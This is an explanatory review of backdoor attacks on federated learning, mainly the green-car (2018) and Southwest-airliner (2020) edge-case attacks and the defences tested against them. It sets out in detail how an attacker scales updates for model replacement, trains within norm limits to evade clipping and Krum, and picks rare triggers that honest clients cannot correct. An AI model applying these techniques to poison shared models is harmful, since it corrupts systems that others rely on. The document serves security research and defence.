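# Edge-case backdoors: planted errors on rare inputs in safety-relevant vision systems

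## Federated learning, backdoors and rare inputs

A vision model can recognise aircraft in nearly any photograph and still label one airline's planes as trucks. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted this error for Southwest Airlines planes in a classifier for small images of everyday objects. They used federated learning, in which many parties each train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changed model. The attack needed only one dishonest party, taking part from time to time.

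*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard method. The motivation was privacy, since phones hold photographs and typed messages that would make good training data but that their owners may not want to upload. The method has since spread, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes uses that range from a handful of hospitals or companies, each with a great deal of data, to very large numbers of phones with a little data each. In all of them the raw data stays where it is, so whoever coordinates the training cannot check it. McMahan and colleagues mentioned participants that send corrupted contributions, but left them outside the scope of their paper.

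### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds, and a server coordinates them. At the start of a round the server holds the global model, w, which for this purpose is a long list of numbers, the weights of a neural network. It picks a random subset S of the participating parties, or clients, and sends each of them a copy of w. Client i trains that copy on its own n_i examples, usually going through them several times in small batches and adjusting the weights after each batch so as to reduce the error. It then returns the resulting local model, w_i. The difference w_i − w is the client's update. The server combines the updates into the next global model:

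w_next = w + Σ (n_i / n_S)(w_i − w)

The sum runs over the clients in S, and n_S is the total number of examples they hold. The next round starts from w_next. The whole method is called federated averaging, and the formula for combining the updates is its aggregation rule.

The server gives more weight to updates from clients with more data, but it relies on each client to report its own amount and cannot check the figure. Suppose ten clients hold 100 images each, so that each update has a weight of one tenth. If one client reports 900 images instead, the total n_S becomes 1,800 and that client's weight rises to one half. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, weights all clients equally, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

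McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two digit-recognition networks gave a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights. When both had started from the same weights, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this result by starting every client in a round from the same weights w.

Federated learning does not depend on clients having similar data. The data on a phone reflects its owner's habits, and McMahan and colleagues expected no single client's data to represent the whole population. Honest updates therefore differ, sometimes by a lot, which makes dishonest ones harder to spot.

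### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor, planted during training, makes a model give a chosen wrong answer (the target label) on inputs with a certain feature (the trigger) and behave normally on others. In the aircraft case, the trigger is a Southwest plane and the target label is "truck". *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) contrasts backdoors with untargeted attacks, which are meant to make the model worse at its whole task. Untargeted attacks are easier to notice because accuracy drops, whereas a defender usually does not know which inputs to check for a backdoor.

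Researchers report two numbers for an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model gives the target label. The attacker wants both to be high. If the target label is "truck", a model that answers "truck" to every picture has an attack success rate of 100%, but its low clean accuracy would quickly expose the attack.

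How an attacker plants the backdoor depends on how much of the client it controls. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training data, for instance by adding pictures with false labels, and the client then trains normally. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training procedure and the model the client returns. It can enlarge the client's update to outweigh those of other clients, or keep it small enough to pass as ordinary. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) also describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker rewrites the client's data every round after inspecting the current global model, but the client still trains as instructed.

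Some attackers trigger a backdoor by adding a mark to the image, such as a small pattern of pixels. They need access both during training and when the model is in use, because somebody has to put the mark on the input. A natural trigger, such as an airline's paint scheme, is already part of the scene, so the error occurs without anyone tampering with the image. Edge-case examples are natural inputs that are rare or absent in the training and test data. In an edge-case backdoor, membership in a set of such examples is itself the trigger.

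The two kinds of trigger may have more in common than this suggests. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) added a pixel pattern to common inputs on which attacks had failed. The attacks then worked, and backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85% on handwritten digits and 25% on everyday images. They attribute this to the pattern moving an ordinary picture into a new, rare group.

### Secure aggregation

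A client's update can reveal what it trained on, even if the data never leaves the client. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with separate weights for each word. Only the weights for words the user has typed change, so the update reveals which words those were. The paper proposes secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

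Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose clients A, B and C have the one-number updates 3, 5 and 4, and all sums wrap around at 100. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts: 20 for A and B, 31 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. Client A sends 3 + 20 + 31 = 54. Client B sends 5 − 20 + 8 = −7, which wraps to 93, and client C sends 4 − 31 − 8 = −35, which wraps to 65. Each of these numbers looks random to the server, but their sum is 212, which wraps to 12, the true total.

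If a phone loses its connection halfway, some masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that those still connected can supply enough pieces for the server to subtract the leftover masks. A second mask on every update prevents the server from using these pieces to uncover the update of a client that was merely late.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes the design of a working system, puts the protocol's practical limit at groups of hundreds of users, because the server's computation grows with the square of the group's size. To cover more users, the server can add up the totals of several groups. *DisAgg* (2026) still counts the protection of individual contributions among the central requirements for a practical system.

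A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates cannot search for an unusual one, which makes backdoors harder to stop. Many proposed defences depend on that search, and Lycklama and colleagues judge that most of them would take too much computation to run under encryption. Their own system only requires each client to attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update stays within a size limit.

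### Aggregation rules that limit one client's influence

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single dishonest client who knows the other updates can set any weighted sum, including a plain average, to any value it chooses. The client adds up the others' contributions and sends an update that makes up the difference. The rules below all try to prevent this.

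Norm clipping limits the size of each update. The server sets a bound M and measures each update's norm (its length as a vector). If the norm exceeds M, the server scales the update down to length M without changing its direction.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules for combining the values that clients propose for each weight of the network. Both rules treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the highest values and the same fraction of the lowest, then averages the rest.

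The geometric median is the point with the smallest total weighted distance to all the clients' updates, where each whole update is a point in space and each distance is multiplied by the client's weight. Pillutla and colleagues based robust federated aggregation (RFA) on it. The geometric median withstands arbitrary corruption of up to half the total weight. RFA can run on top of secure aggregation as a short series of secure averages, which takes about three times the usual communication.

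Krum assumes that f of the n clients are dishonest. It scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and adopts the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, reported that practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum, and gave the first proof of its robustness nearly a decade after its introduction.

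"Weak differential privacy" combines norm clipping with a little random noise. Full differential privacy uses enough noise to hide any one participant's contribution, but Sun and colleagues wanted only enough to disrupt an attack. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) finds that the weak version offers participants no reasonable privacy.

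The evidence is mixed on how much clipping and noise reduce a model's accuracy on its main task. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that settings strict enough to stop a backdoor also greatly reduced this accuracy. Sun and colleagues, working with handwritten digits, held back the attacks with almost no loss. One difference in set-up seems especially relevant here. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, so honest training kept undoing the damage. With an edge-case backdoor, honest clients have few or no such examples, so their training does little or nothing to undo it.

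### Five updates, one of them far from the rest

Suppose a model has a single weight, and five clients with equal amounts of data return the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.0. Their average is 1.46, which is higher than four of the five updates. The fifth client could have produced any other average by changing its own update. The first four updates add up to 4.3, so sending −4.3 would have brought the average to zero.

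Krum with one assumed attacker compares each update with its two nearest neighbours, since 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. For the update 1.0 these are 0.9 and 1.1, each at a squared distance of 0.01, which makes a score of 0.02. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05 each, 1.3 scores 0.13, and 3.0 scores 6.50. Krum therefore picks 1.0. (The definition that Bareilles and colleagues use takes in one more neighbour and would pick 1.1.)

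| Aggregation rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Average | 1.46 |
| Norm clipping with a bound of 1.5 | 1.16 |
| Weak differential privacy with the same bound | 1.16, plus or minus a small random amount |
| Median | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.13 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 |
| Krum, one assumed attacker | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging the best four | 1.08 |

Every rule except the average keeps the result near the four clients that roughly agree. The server's operator wants this if 3.0 came from an attacker. But 3.0 could equally have come from an honest client whose photographs show something missing from the other four clients' data. In that case, the server has discarded, or at least weakened, the update from which the model could have learned the most. The rules use only the five numbers, which are the same in both cases, so they cannot distinguish the attacker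 from the honest client.

In their proof for Krum, Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the direction that would best improve the model. Under that assumption a distant update is suspicious, but clients with different habits, cameras and surroundings do not satisfy it. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the same work, briefly acknowledges this by listing "biases in local datasets" among the causes of failure, alongside software bugs and attackers. Pillutla and colleagues explicitly leave aside why an update is corrupt. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that median and trimmed-mean rules often become less effective when clients' data differ, and that methods for spotting outliers may confuse natural variation with an attack. In experiments,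 Krum has excluded honest clients along with the attacker.

The opposite mistake is also possible. An attacker who sends an update close to 1.0 passes every rule in the table, and Krum might even adopt that update outright. Blanchard and colleagues allow for this in their proof, which shows that the chosen update will not lie too far from the honest ones, but not that an honest client sent it. A small step in the wrong direction may be enough to plant a backdoor that affects only a few inputs.

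### The tail of the distribution

A data distribution gives the probability of each possible input, and its tail consists of the improbable ones. Wang and colleagues call a set of labelled examples a p-edge-case set if every input x in it has probability P(x) ≤ p, for some small p greater than zero. They exclude p = 0 because inputs wholly outside the distribution are easier to detect. The definition does not restrict the labels, so an attacker can choose them.

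Lycklama and colleagues describe the tail as a mixture of many small groups, such as cars seen from odd angles. Each group is rare, but together they make up a significant part of a natural dataset, so a model that ignored them all would perform poorly. But training methods that learn from rare examples will also learn from rare examples with false labels.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on any one of these groups, because it weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the test set. If a group makes up one in a thousand test images and a backdoor cuts the model's accuracy on it from 95% to zero, overall accuracy falls by 0.095 of a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for chance variation between training runs. If the test set has no images from the group, the error does not affect overall accuracy at all. This was the case for the Southwest planes, which do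 not appear in the standard image set that Wang and colleagues used.

Backdoors on rare inputs also last longer once planted. Lycklama and colleagues planted backdoors in a single round, without a size limit on updates, and let honest training continue. A backdoor on a common way of writing the digit 7 had almost disappeared after a few rounds, whereas one on a rare way of writing it lasted at least 200 rounds. Honest clients had few examples that would correct the rare-input backdoor. With a size limit, the single-round attack failed on both kinds of input, but an attacker who took part in every round could still succeed on rare ones. This attacker's success rate on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds for digits and 500 rounds for everyday images, while on common inputs it stayed below 10% throughout.

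Lycklama and colleagues do not find this especially alarming for most deployments, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be present in round after round. In a large system of phones, that means hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument is weaker for a group of ten hospitals or vehicle makers, where every member may take part in every round and one dishonest member is a tenth of the total.

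## Green cars and striped walls: the first backdoors built on rare features

In 2018 Eugene Bagdasaryan and four colleagues at Cornell Tech released *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which introduced both model poisoning and the use of natural features as triggers in federated learning. They wanted an image classifier to label certain cars as birds and recognise everything else correctly. The conference version appeared in August 2020, after other researchers had published a reply.

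### Three kinds of car

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. From these the group picked out 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. The target label in each case was "bird". (Later papers are loose about this: Wang and colleagues describe the attack as turning green cars into frogs.)

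The group divided the training images unevenly among 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. Only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature. After the group set aside three images of each kind for testing, the attacker had 27 green cars, 18 cars with racing stripes or 9 cars in front of striped walls. The attacker mixed these with several hundred correctly labelled images so that its model would learn the exception without getting worse at the main task.

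The group measured the attack success rate on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three held-back images. A rate near 100% therefore means that the model misclassified nearly every variation of three photographs, which is weak evidence about green cars in general.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues wanted features that other clients' data would rarely contain, so that honest training would not undo the backdoor. Rarity also protected clean accuracy. The attack still succeeded if honest clients had similar images, but the backdoor faded faster.

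The paper illustrates the advantage of a natural trigger with an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A backdoor would make every car that uses the model misread the unaltered advertisement, whereas the attacker would otherwise have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. An attacker who wants to control when the error occurs can choose a trigger only they possess, such as an unusual hat.

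### How fast the backdoors faded

In the main test, the attacker took part in a single round. The success rate immediately jumped to almost 100%, with no effect on clean accuracy, and then declined gradually over the next 95 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned the training data could not plant the backdoor in one round.

The backdoor's success rate dropped soon after the attack, then rose again before fading. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which produced a backdoored model very close to the global model. Most of the models immediately around it lacked the backdoor, so the larger steps of honest clients soon removed it. But the attack had already shifted the global model in the backdoor's direction, and further training often brought the backdoor back.

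The striped wall worked better than the green cars, though the paper shows this only as curves and doesn't state how long each backdoor lasted. It suggests that green cars resembled the honest clients' data more closely, so honest updates were more likely to overwrite that backdoor. This is plausible, since a green car differs from thousands of correctly labelled cars only in its colour. But a handful of features, with three test photographs each, is too few to separate the effect of rarity from that of other differences. For example, a network may learn a striped background more easily than a paint colour.

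A second experiment, with a model trained to predict the next word in Reddit posts, also supports the idea. The group planted backdoors that made the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word. Backdoors on common openings, such as "like driving", faded sooner than those on unusual openings with a common last word. Even the "like driving" backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

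An attacker with several clients could keep a backdoor working by attacking repeatedly. With 1% of the image clients, the attacker did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. In the word task, eight compromised clients out of about 80,000 were enough for a 50% success rate. Data poisoning needed far more, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its introduction gives 400 clients, while its results give 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000.

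### Model replacement

Averaging dilutes every update, and model replacement cancels this dilution. The attacker starts from the global model w, trains a backdoored model x, and scales up the difference x − w so that the average comes out at x.

The size of the enlargement follows from the averaging formula. Let a be the attacker's client, and let the sums run over the honest clients in the round. The attacker wants the next global model to equal x:

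x = w + (n_a / n_S)(w_a − w) + Σ (n_i / n_S)(w_i − w)

Solving for the attacker's update gives

w_a − w = (n_S / n_a)(x − w) − Σ (n_i / n_a)(w_i − w)

The attacker can compute the term with x if it knows its share of the round's data. It usually cannot compute the sum, because that depends on updates the honest clients have not yet sent. So it leaves the sum out and sends (n_S / n_a)(x − w). Putting this back into the averaging formula gives

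w_next = x + Σ (n_i / n_S)(w_i − w)

The attack therefore misses x by exactly the honest clients' combined contribution. This contribution is small when the model has nearly converged, because honest clients have little left to learn in common and their remaining updates mostly reflect peculiarities of their own data, which largely cancel out. Early in training, the honest updates are large and tend to agree, so the result is far from x.

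Suppose a model has one weight, currently 2.0, and the attacker is one of five equal clients and wants the weight to be 2.4. The server averages the five updates, so the attacker sends 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. Late in training, the honest updates might be 0.05, −0.03, 0.02 and −0.06. They add up to −0.02 and shift the average by −0.004, so the new weight is 2.396. Earlier in training, the honest updates might be 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. They shift the average by 0.86, so the new weight is 3.26.

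Wang and colleagues say the attack requires a model that has nearly converged, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues say replacement can work in any round but works better late. In the latter group's word-prediction experiment, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last. The requirement may not hinder attackers much in practice, because operators often keep training a federated model after it has converged and is in use.

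The image attack used a scaling factor of 100, although only ten clients took part in each round, because the server moved the global model just a tenth of the way towards the clients' average. Each update therefore had a weight of one hundredth. Such small steps also correct errors slowly. In tests with an added mark as the trigger, Dao and colleagues found that a model moved a tenth of the way each round took longer to absorb a backdoor but also kept it longer after the attack stopped. Some of the persistence in the 2018 experiment may come from this server setting rather than the rarity of the trigger.

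Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that a server could miss even an update multiplied by 100, because secure aggregation hides individual updates and honest ones vary too much for the server to reject everything unusual. They tested this variation among honest clients on an image task, when the global model had already reached 91% accuracy. Over 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 clients returned at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The group also showed that an attacker can add a penalty for looking unusual to its own training objective. However, a server doesn't need to identify the attacker if it limits the size of every update.

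### The 2019 reply: clipping and a little noise

Sun and colleagues at Google tested such a limit in 2019. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with roughly 100 images from each, and treated every writer as a client. The server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by certain writers as 1s, but did not need it to misread anyone else's 7s. Most tests had 30 target writers and about 300 target images in total.

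Without a defence, the attack's success depended heavily on how many clients the attacker controlled. Sun and colleagues compared 3.3% of clients, or one attacker in every round, with 0.33%, or one attacker every ten rounds. The attack became much weaker once the share fell below 1%. It also became harder as the number of target writers grew from 10 to 50, because the model had more exceptions to learn and honest clients could hold more correctly labelled examples that counteracted them.

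Norm clipping counters the scaling step by limiting the length of every client's update. If the limit is M and a round has 30 equally weighted clients, one attacker can move the global model by at most M/30. With M = 3, that is 0.1, so the attacker can replace the model in one round only if its backdoored model lies within 0.1 of the current one. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit and trained its model to stay within it.

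In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a limit of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. This limit stopped the attack even with an attacker in every round, and had almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose to work by itself, but adding a little random noise to each weight reduced the attack further without much loss of accuracy. The paper gives the noise as 0.025, but calls this a variance in the text and uses the symbol for standard deviation in a caption. The noise would be about six times as large if 0.025 is the variance than if it is the standard deviation.

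Later tests mostly confirm the result for images. Lycklama and colleagues repeated the attacks on green cars and on Sun's 7s. With no limit, an attacker present in every round kept the success rate above 80% for the cars and 95% for the digits. Suitable limits prevented both attacks, even when the attacker used newer methods designed with a limit in mind, and hardly reduced clean accuracy. The protection weakened when the attacker controlled a large share of the clients in each round. The success rate passed 50% when that share reached about a quarter for the digits and half for the cars. Dao and colleagues tested an attack that used an added mark and a single round of model replacement. Clipping cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to zero.

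The right limit differs between systems. Updates from honest clients usually shrink during training, so a limit that suits the start may be too high later. Lycklama and colleagues had the server reset the limit each round to 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates, which worked for both tasks.

Clipping has worked less well on text. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise with 1,000 clients per round, the word-prediction attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. The clipping limit did block the backdoors for five of the ten trigger sentences, because they required a larger update than the server allowed. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* reports a similar test on Reddit comments, where clipping left success rates of about 62%, 60% and 70% on three backdoors. Adding noise reduced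 the first two only to 57% and 55%.

Researchers still use the striped walls as a test case. *MARS* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting malicious updates, reports an 80% success rate for this trigger under plain averaging and 0% with its own defence.

### Would a rarer trigger survive?

Sun and colleagues did not claim to have tried the strongest possible attack, noting that an attacker who could take part in many rounds might find a better strategy within the size limit. Their choice of trigger also made the defence easier, because honest clients had plenty of correctly labelled 7s. Even green cars may not have been especially rare, since Lycklama and colleagues class them with common inputs rather than with images from the tail of the distribution.

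The 2018 paper already contained a sign that a rarer trigger might need a smaller change to the model. For one word-prediction backdoor, the group measured how large an update the attacker needed to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The update's length was 53.3, but it fell to 26.7 when they replaced "is" with the much rarer word "tastes". If the same held for images, an attacker with a sufficiently unusual trigger might be able to keep the update within a size limit loose enough for honest clients. Wang and colleagues investigated this in 2020 using the Southwest planes.

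## Airliners labelled as trucks: the edge-case attack of 2020

Wang and colleagues subtitled their paper "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", in answer to Sun and colleagues' *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* The eight researchers, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, reused the earlier paper's defences and its attacker who returns at regular intervals, but changed the trigger. In their main tests, no honest client had any pictures of the kind the attack targeted.

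### The Southwest photographs

The group downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest aircraft from Google Images and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images. They kept 196 for training and 49 for testing, then added copies of each photograph rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, bringing the totals to 784 training images and 196 test images. The attacker labelled the training images "truck".

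The researchers split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 200 clients in random, unequal shares, and the server picked ten clients per round. Training started from a network that had largely learned its main task, classifying 77.68% of ordinary test images correctly. In most tests, one attacker took part every tenth round, or 50 times in 500 rounds. *TASER* (2026), which proposes a defence for drone swarms that train a shared model without a central server, tests against the same attack, also with 200 clients and ten per round.

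The 196 test images come from only 49 photographs, so each photograph accounts for about two percentage points of the attack success rate. This is a sounder test than the three held-back cars of 2018, but all the photographs came from one image search. At 32 × 32 pixels, little of an airline's paintwork is visible except its colours, so the model may have learned to react to blue aeroplanes rather than to Southwest's in particular.

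The paper gives most of its results as curves and describes them in words, so exact success rates are scarce.

### How the group estimated rarity

An edge-case set holds only inputs with P(x) ≤ p, but Wang and colleagues do not say how small p should be. A fixed value would not help much, because there are so many possible images that any particular one, even an ordinary photograph of a cat, is very improbable. Density is more useful, as it measures how much probability lies around an image compared with elsewhere.

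To estimate density, the attacker runs ordinary images through a trained network and records the numbers that its last layer produces. (The preprint by Wang and colleagues names the layer before it.) Each image becomes a short list of numbers, z, and images of the same class tend to lie close together. The attacker then fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds with one cloud for each class:

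p(z) = Σ π_k N(z; μ_k, C_k)

Here π_k is the share of images in cloud k, μ_k is the cloud's centre and C_k describes its spread. The attacker can drop a candidate image with a high density from the set because it is not rare.

Suppose z is a single number and there are two classes of equal size, centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The log density is about −1.7 for an image at 0.5, about −13.4 for one at 5, halfway between the classes, and about −14.1 for one at −5, on the far side of the first class. The last two images are both rare by this measure, but the one at 5 looks like a mixture of the two classes, while the one at −5 looks like an extreme case of the first class, or like neither class.

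The paper plots this estimate for handwriting, where digits from old Swedish church records have a much lower density than those in a standard test set. It has no such plot for the Southwest planes, which count as rare because CIFAR-10 contains none of them. The estimate also depends on the network, whose last layer mainly keeps information that helps separate its classes. If a Southwest plane produced much the same numbers as any other plane, its density would be normal even though no client had trained on one.

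### Three levels of access

An attacker with access only to the client's data trains as instructed, on a mixture of mislabelled planes and ordinary pictures with correct labels. This was enough to plant the backdoor under plain averaging, whereas data poisoning in the 2018 car experiment had needed a far larger share of the clients. The backdoor was weak when the mixture had too few planes, and also weaker when the data was all planes.

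An attacker who also controls the training can use projected gradient descent. The attacker sets a maximum distance δ from the global model and trains towards the backdoor, moving the model straight back to distance δ whenever it goes further. If the model has moved 4 units and δ is 1, the attacker keeps a quarter of the change and continues training. Norm clipping uses the same arithmetic, but the server clips only once, after training, and a backdoor may stop working when its update is cut to a quarter. Repeating the step during training lets the attacker search for a backdoor that fits within the limit.

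The third attack combines this with model replacement. The attacker trains within a smaller distance, then scales up its update while keeping it within the limit. With ten equal clients, it would train within δ/10 and multiply the update by ten. With or without scaling, the attacker can move the global model by at most δ/10 in a round. But if the honest updates are small, scaling brings the average close to a model the attacker has trained, instead of a tenth of the way towards one.

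Wang and colleagues ran these attacks against four defences on the aircraft task, with one attacker every ten rounds:

| The attacker controls | Norm clipping | RFA | Multi-Krum | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | Succeeds slowly | Succeeds slowly | Fails | Fails |
| Data and training, with a limit on distance | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same, with model replacement | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | No test |

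The data-only attack fails against Krum and Multi-Krum because training on mislabelled planes usually moves the model a long way, which puts its update far from the others, and both rules select updates that lie close together. Norm clipping shortens such an update and RFA gives it less weight, but neither discards it, so its remaining effect can add up over many attacks. Against a model that classifies the mood of tweets, however, the data-only attack got past Multi-Krum and failed only against Krum.

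Krum did worse than no defence once the attacker could keep its update small. Krum adopts a single client's update, so when it picks the attacker's, no honest updates dilute the backdoor. The group therefore saw no need to test model replacement against Krum.

These results show what a well-informed attacker can do. The researchers knew which defence they faced, and they adjusted the distance-limited attack after a first version failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, according to the preprint's appendix. A real attacker would have to guess more, although it could check each new global model it received for signs of the backdoor.

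The group also chose how strong to make the defences, setting them so that the model still learned its main task well. They told the paper's reviewers that a stricter clipping limit hurt both the backdoor and the main task, sometimes so badly that training did not converge. At a reviewer's request, they added the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which resisted the attack for longer than Krum or RFA. The attacker needed about 1,500 rounds to reach a success rate of 35%. The group does not claim that its attacks would defeat every defence.

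### When honest clients hold the same pictures

The central test varied how the rare pictures were split between the attacker and honest clients. The attacker held all of them in the first case, half in the second and a tenth in the third. The rest, correctly labelled, were shared among about 2% of the honest clients in the second case and about 5% in the third. Across all five tasks, two of them on text, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of the rare examples. Wang and colleagues still describe it as relatively strong when the examples were split evenly.

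They believe that the honest clients' training erases the backdoor, and the usual training rule for classifiers shows how. The network gives each class a score for a picture and turns the scores into probabilities. Let q be the probability of "truck" for a Southwest plane, and suppose the rest goes to "airplane". Training on a copy labelled "truck" raises the truck score in proportion to 1 − q, while training on a copy labelled "airplane" lowers it in proportion to q. Once the backdoor is firmly in place, with q at 0.95, a correctly labelled copy changes the score 19 times as strongly as a mislabelled one. If no honest client has a copy, honest training can damage the backdoor only by accident, while adjusting the same weights for other pictures.

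One reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues had expected a much lower success rate when equal numbers of pictures had right and wrong labels. However, the amount of training on each set also depends on how often the clients holding it take part. In the aircraft version of this test, the attacker held 100 pictures and took part once in ten rounds. Five honest clients held 20 pictures each. With ten places per round and about 200 clients, these five together took part about 2.5 times in ten rounds. Those ten rounds therefore included about 50 correctly labelled pictures and 100 from the attacker.

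The two pushes balance when 100 × (1 − q) = 50 × q, which gives q = 0.67, so the model would still output "truck". Now suppose the attacker has 20 of the 200 pictures and ten honest clients have 18 each. Together, the honest clients take part about five times in ten rounds and contribute 90 pictures to the attacker's 20, so q settles at 0.18 and the model outputs "airplane". This calculation treats all the photographs as identical and ignores the details of averaging, so it does not predict the paper's curves. It does suggest that an attacker can prevail by taking part more regularly than the few clients who could correct the model.

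This is the paper's best evidence that rarity matters, because the pictures and the target label stay the same while the honest clients' data changes. Comparing the Southwest planes with the green cars gives much weaker evidence, since the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### How often the attacker must take part

Wang and colleagues tested the data-only attack on the aircraft task while varying how often the attacker took part. In one series, a single attacker participated every 1, 10, 20 or 100 rounds. In the other, the attacker controlled 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the clients, which took part only when the server selected them.

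With 200 clients, 0.5% is a single client. The server picks it once every 20 rounds on average, so it attacks about as often as under the 20-round schedule. At 5% the attacker has ten clients, and one of them takes part every other round on average. But selection is random, so a lone attacker has about an 8% chance of missing any given stretch of 50 rounds, and at 5% the server may pick several attackers in the same round.

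The share of clients an attacker controls therefore doesn't fully describe an attack. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks in which several clients jointly plant a backdoor, mostly with added marks as triggers. They conclude that a model's exposure depends on the malicious updates that reach it, and that most of the studies they reviewed report only how many clients the attacker controls.

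In both series, less frequent attacks planted the backdoor more slowly. Wang and colleagues conclude that even very infrequent attacks succeed if training runs long enough. That may be true of the Southwest planes, but it depends on how much of the backdoor remains between attacks.

Suppose each attack closes a tenth of the remaining gap to a complete backdoor, and honest training removes 1% of the backdoor in every round. With an attack every ten rounds, the backdoor levels off at about 54% of full strength, measured just after an attack. With an attack every 100 rounds, it levels off at about 15%, however long training continues. The backdoor approaches full strength at any attack frequency only if honest training removes none of it. An attacker who appears infrequently therefore needs a trigger that honest clients rarely correct, and depends on the trigger's rarity even more than an attacker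 who appears in every round.

Half a percent of a million phones would be 5,000 devices, but one dishonest company in a consortium of 20 makes up 5% of the participants, the highest share the group tested.

### Natural triggers before Southwest

All three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Wang and colleagues kept their positive ratings after reading the group's replies, and the meta-reviewer called the work technically sound. But one reviewer questioned whether edge-case backdoors were new, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already used another natural trigger, cars with racing stripes.

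The group replied that a natural feature need not be rare. For example, aeroplanes against a blue sky share a natural feature but are common, while planes of the Icelandic airline WOW are probably scarce in any collection. The group suggested that the striped cars had not been "edge-case enough", and cited the poor results of data poisoning in 2018 as evidence.

The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is nearly circular. If a failed attack shows that its trigger was too common and a successful one shows that its trigger was rare, then no result could count against the theory. Measuring rarity independently would avoid this, and the group had a way to do so but did not use it in the published comparison with the cars. Two other differences between the experiments could each have weakened data poisoning in 2018. The attacker had at most 27 training pictures of the chosen kind, against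 784 in the Southwest task, and the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the clients' average.

Lycklama and colleagues later found that backdoors on rare ways of writing a digit outlast those on common ways. This is better support for the distinction because it compares common and rare inputs within the same task.

### Would any foreign picture count?

The same reviewer's harder objection was that a network trained on handwritten digits would presumably assign a low density to almost anything else, including photographs of frogs and images made to confuse it. A low density therefore does not show that a picture comes from the tail of the distribution rather than from outside it. The reviewer called the construction of edge-case sets "loosely defined".

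The group agreed that photographs would work as triggers in a digit classifier, but replied that nobody is likely to use a digit classifier on photographs, so such a backdoor would have little practical use. They also agreed that constructing a good edge-case set is not trivial. Their paper gives a different reason for excluding p = 0, which is that such inputs are easier to detect.

The cited work is about detecting unusual images, which requires access to the images. A server in federated learning sees at most the clients' updates, so detection during training depends on whether an update computed from such images can be distinguished from other updates.

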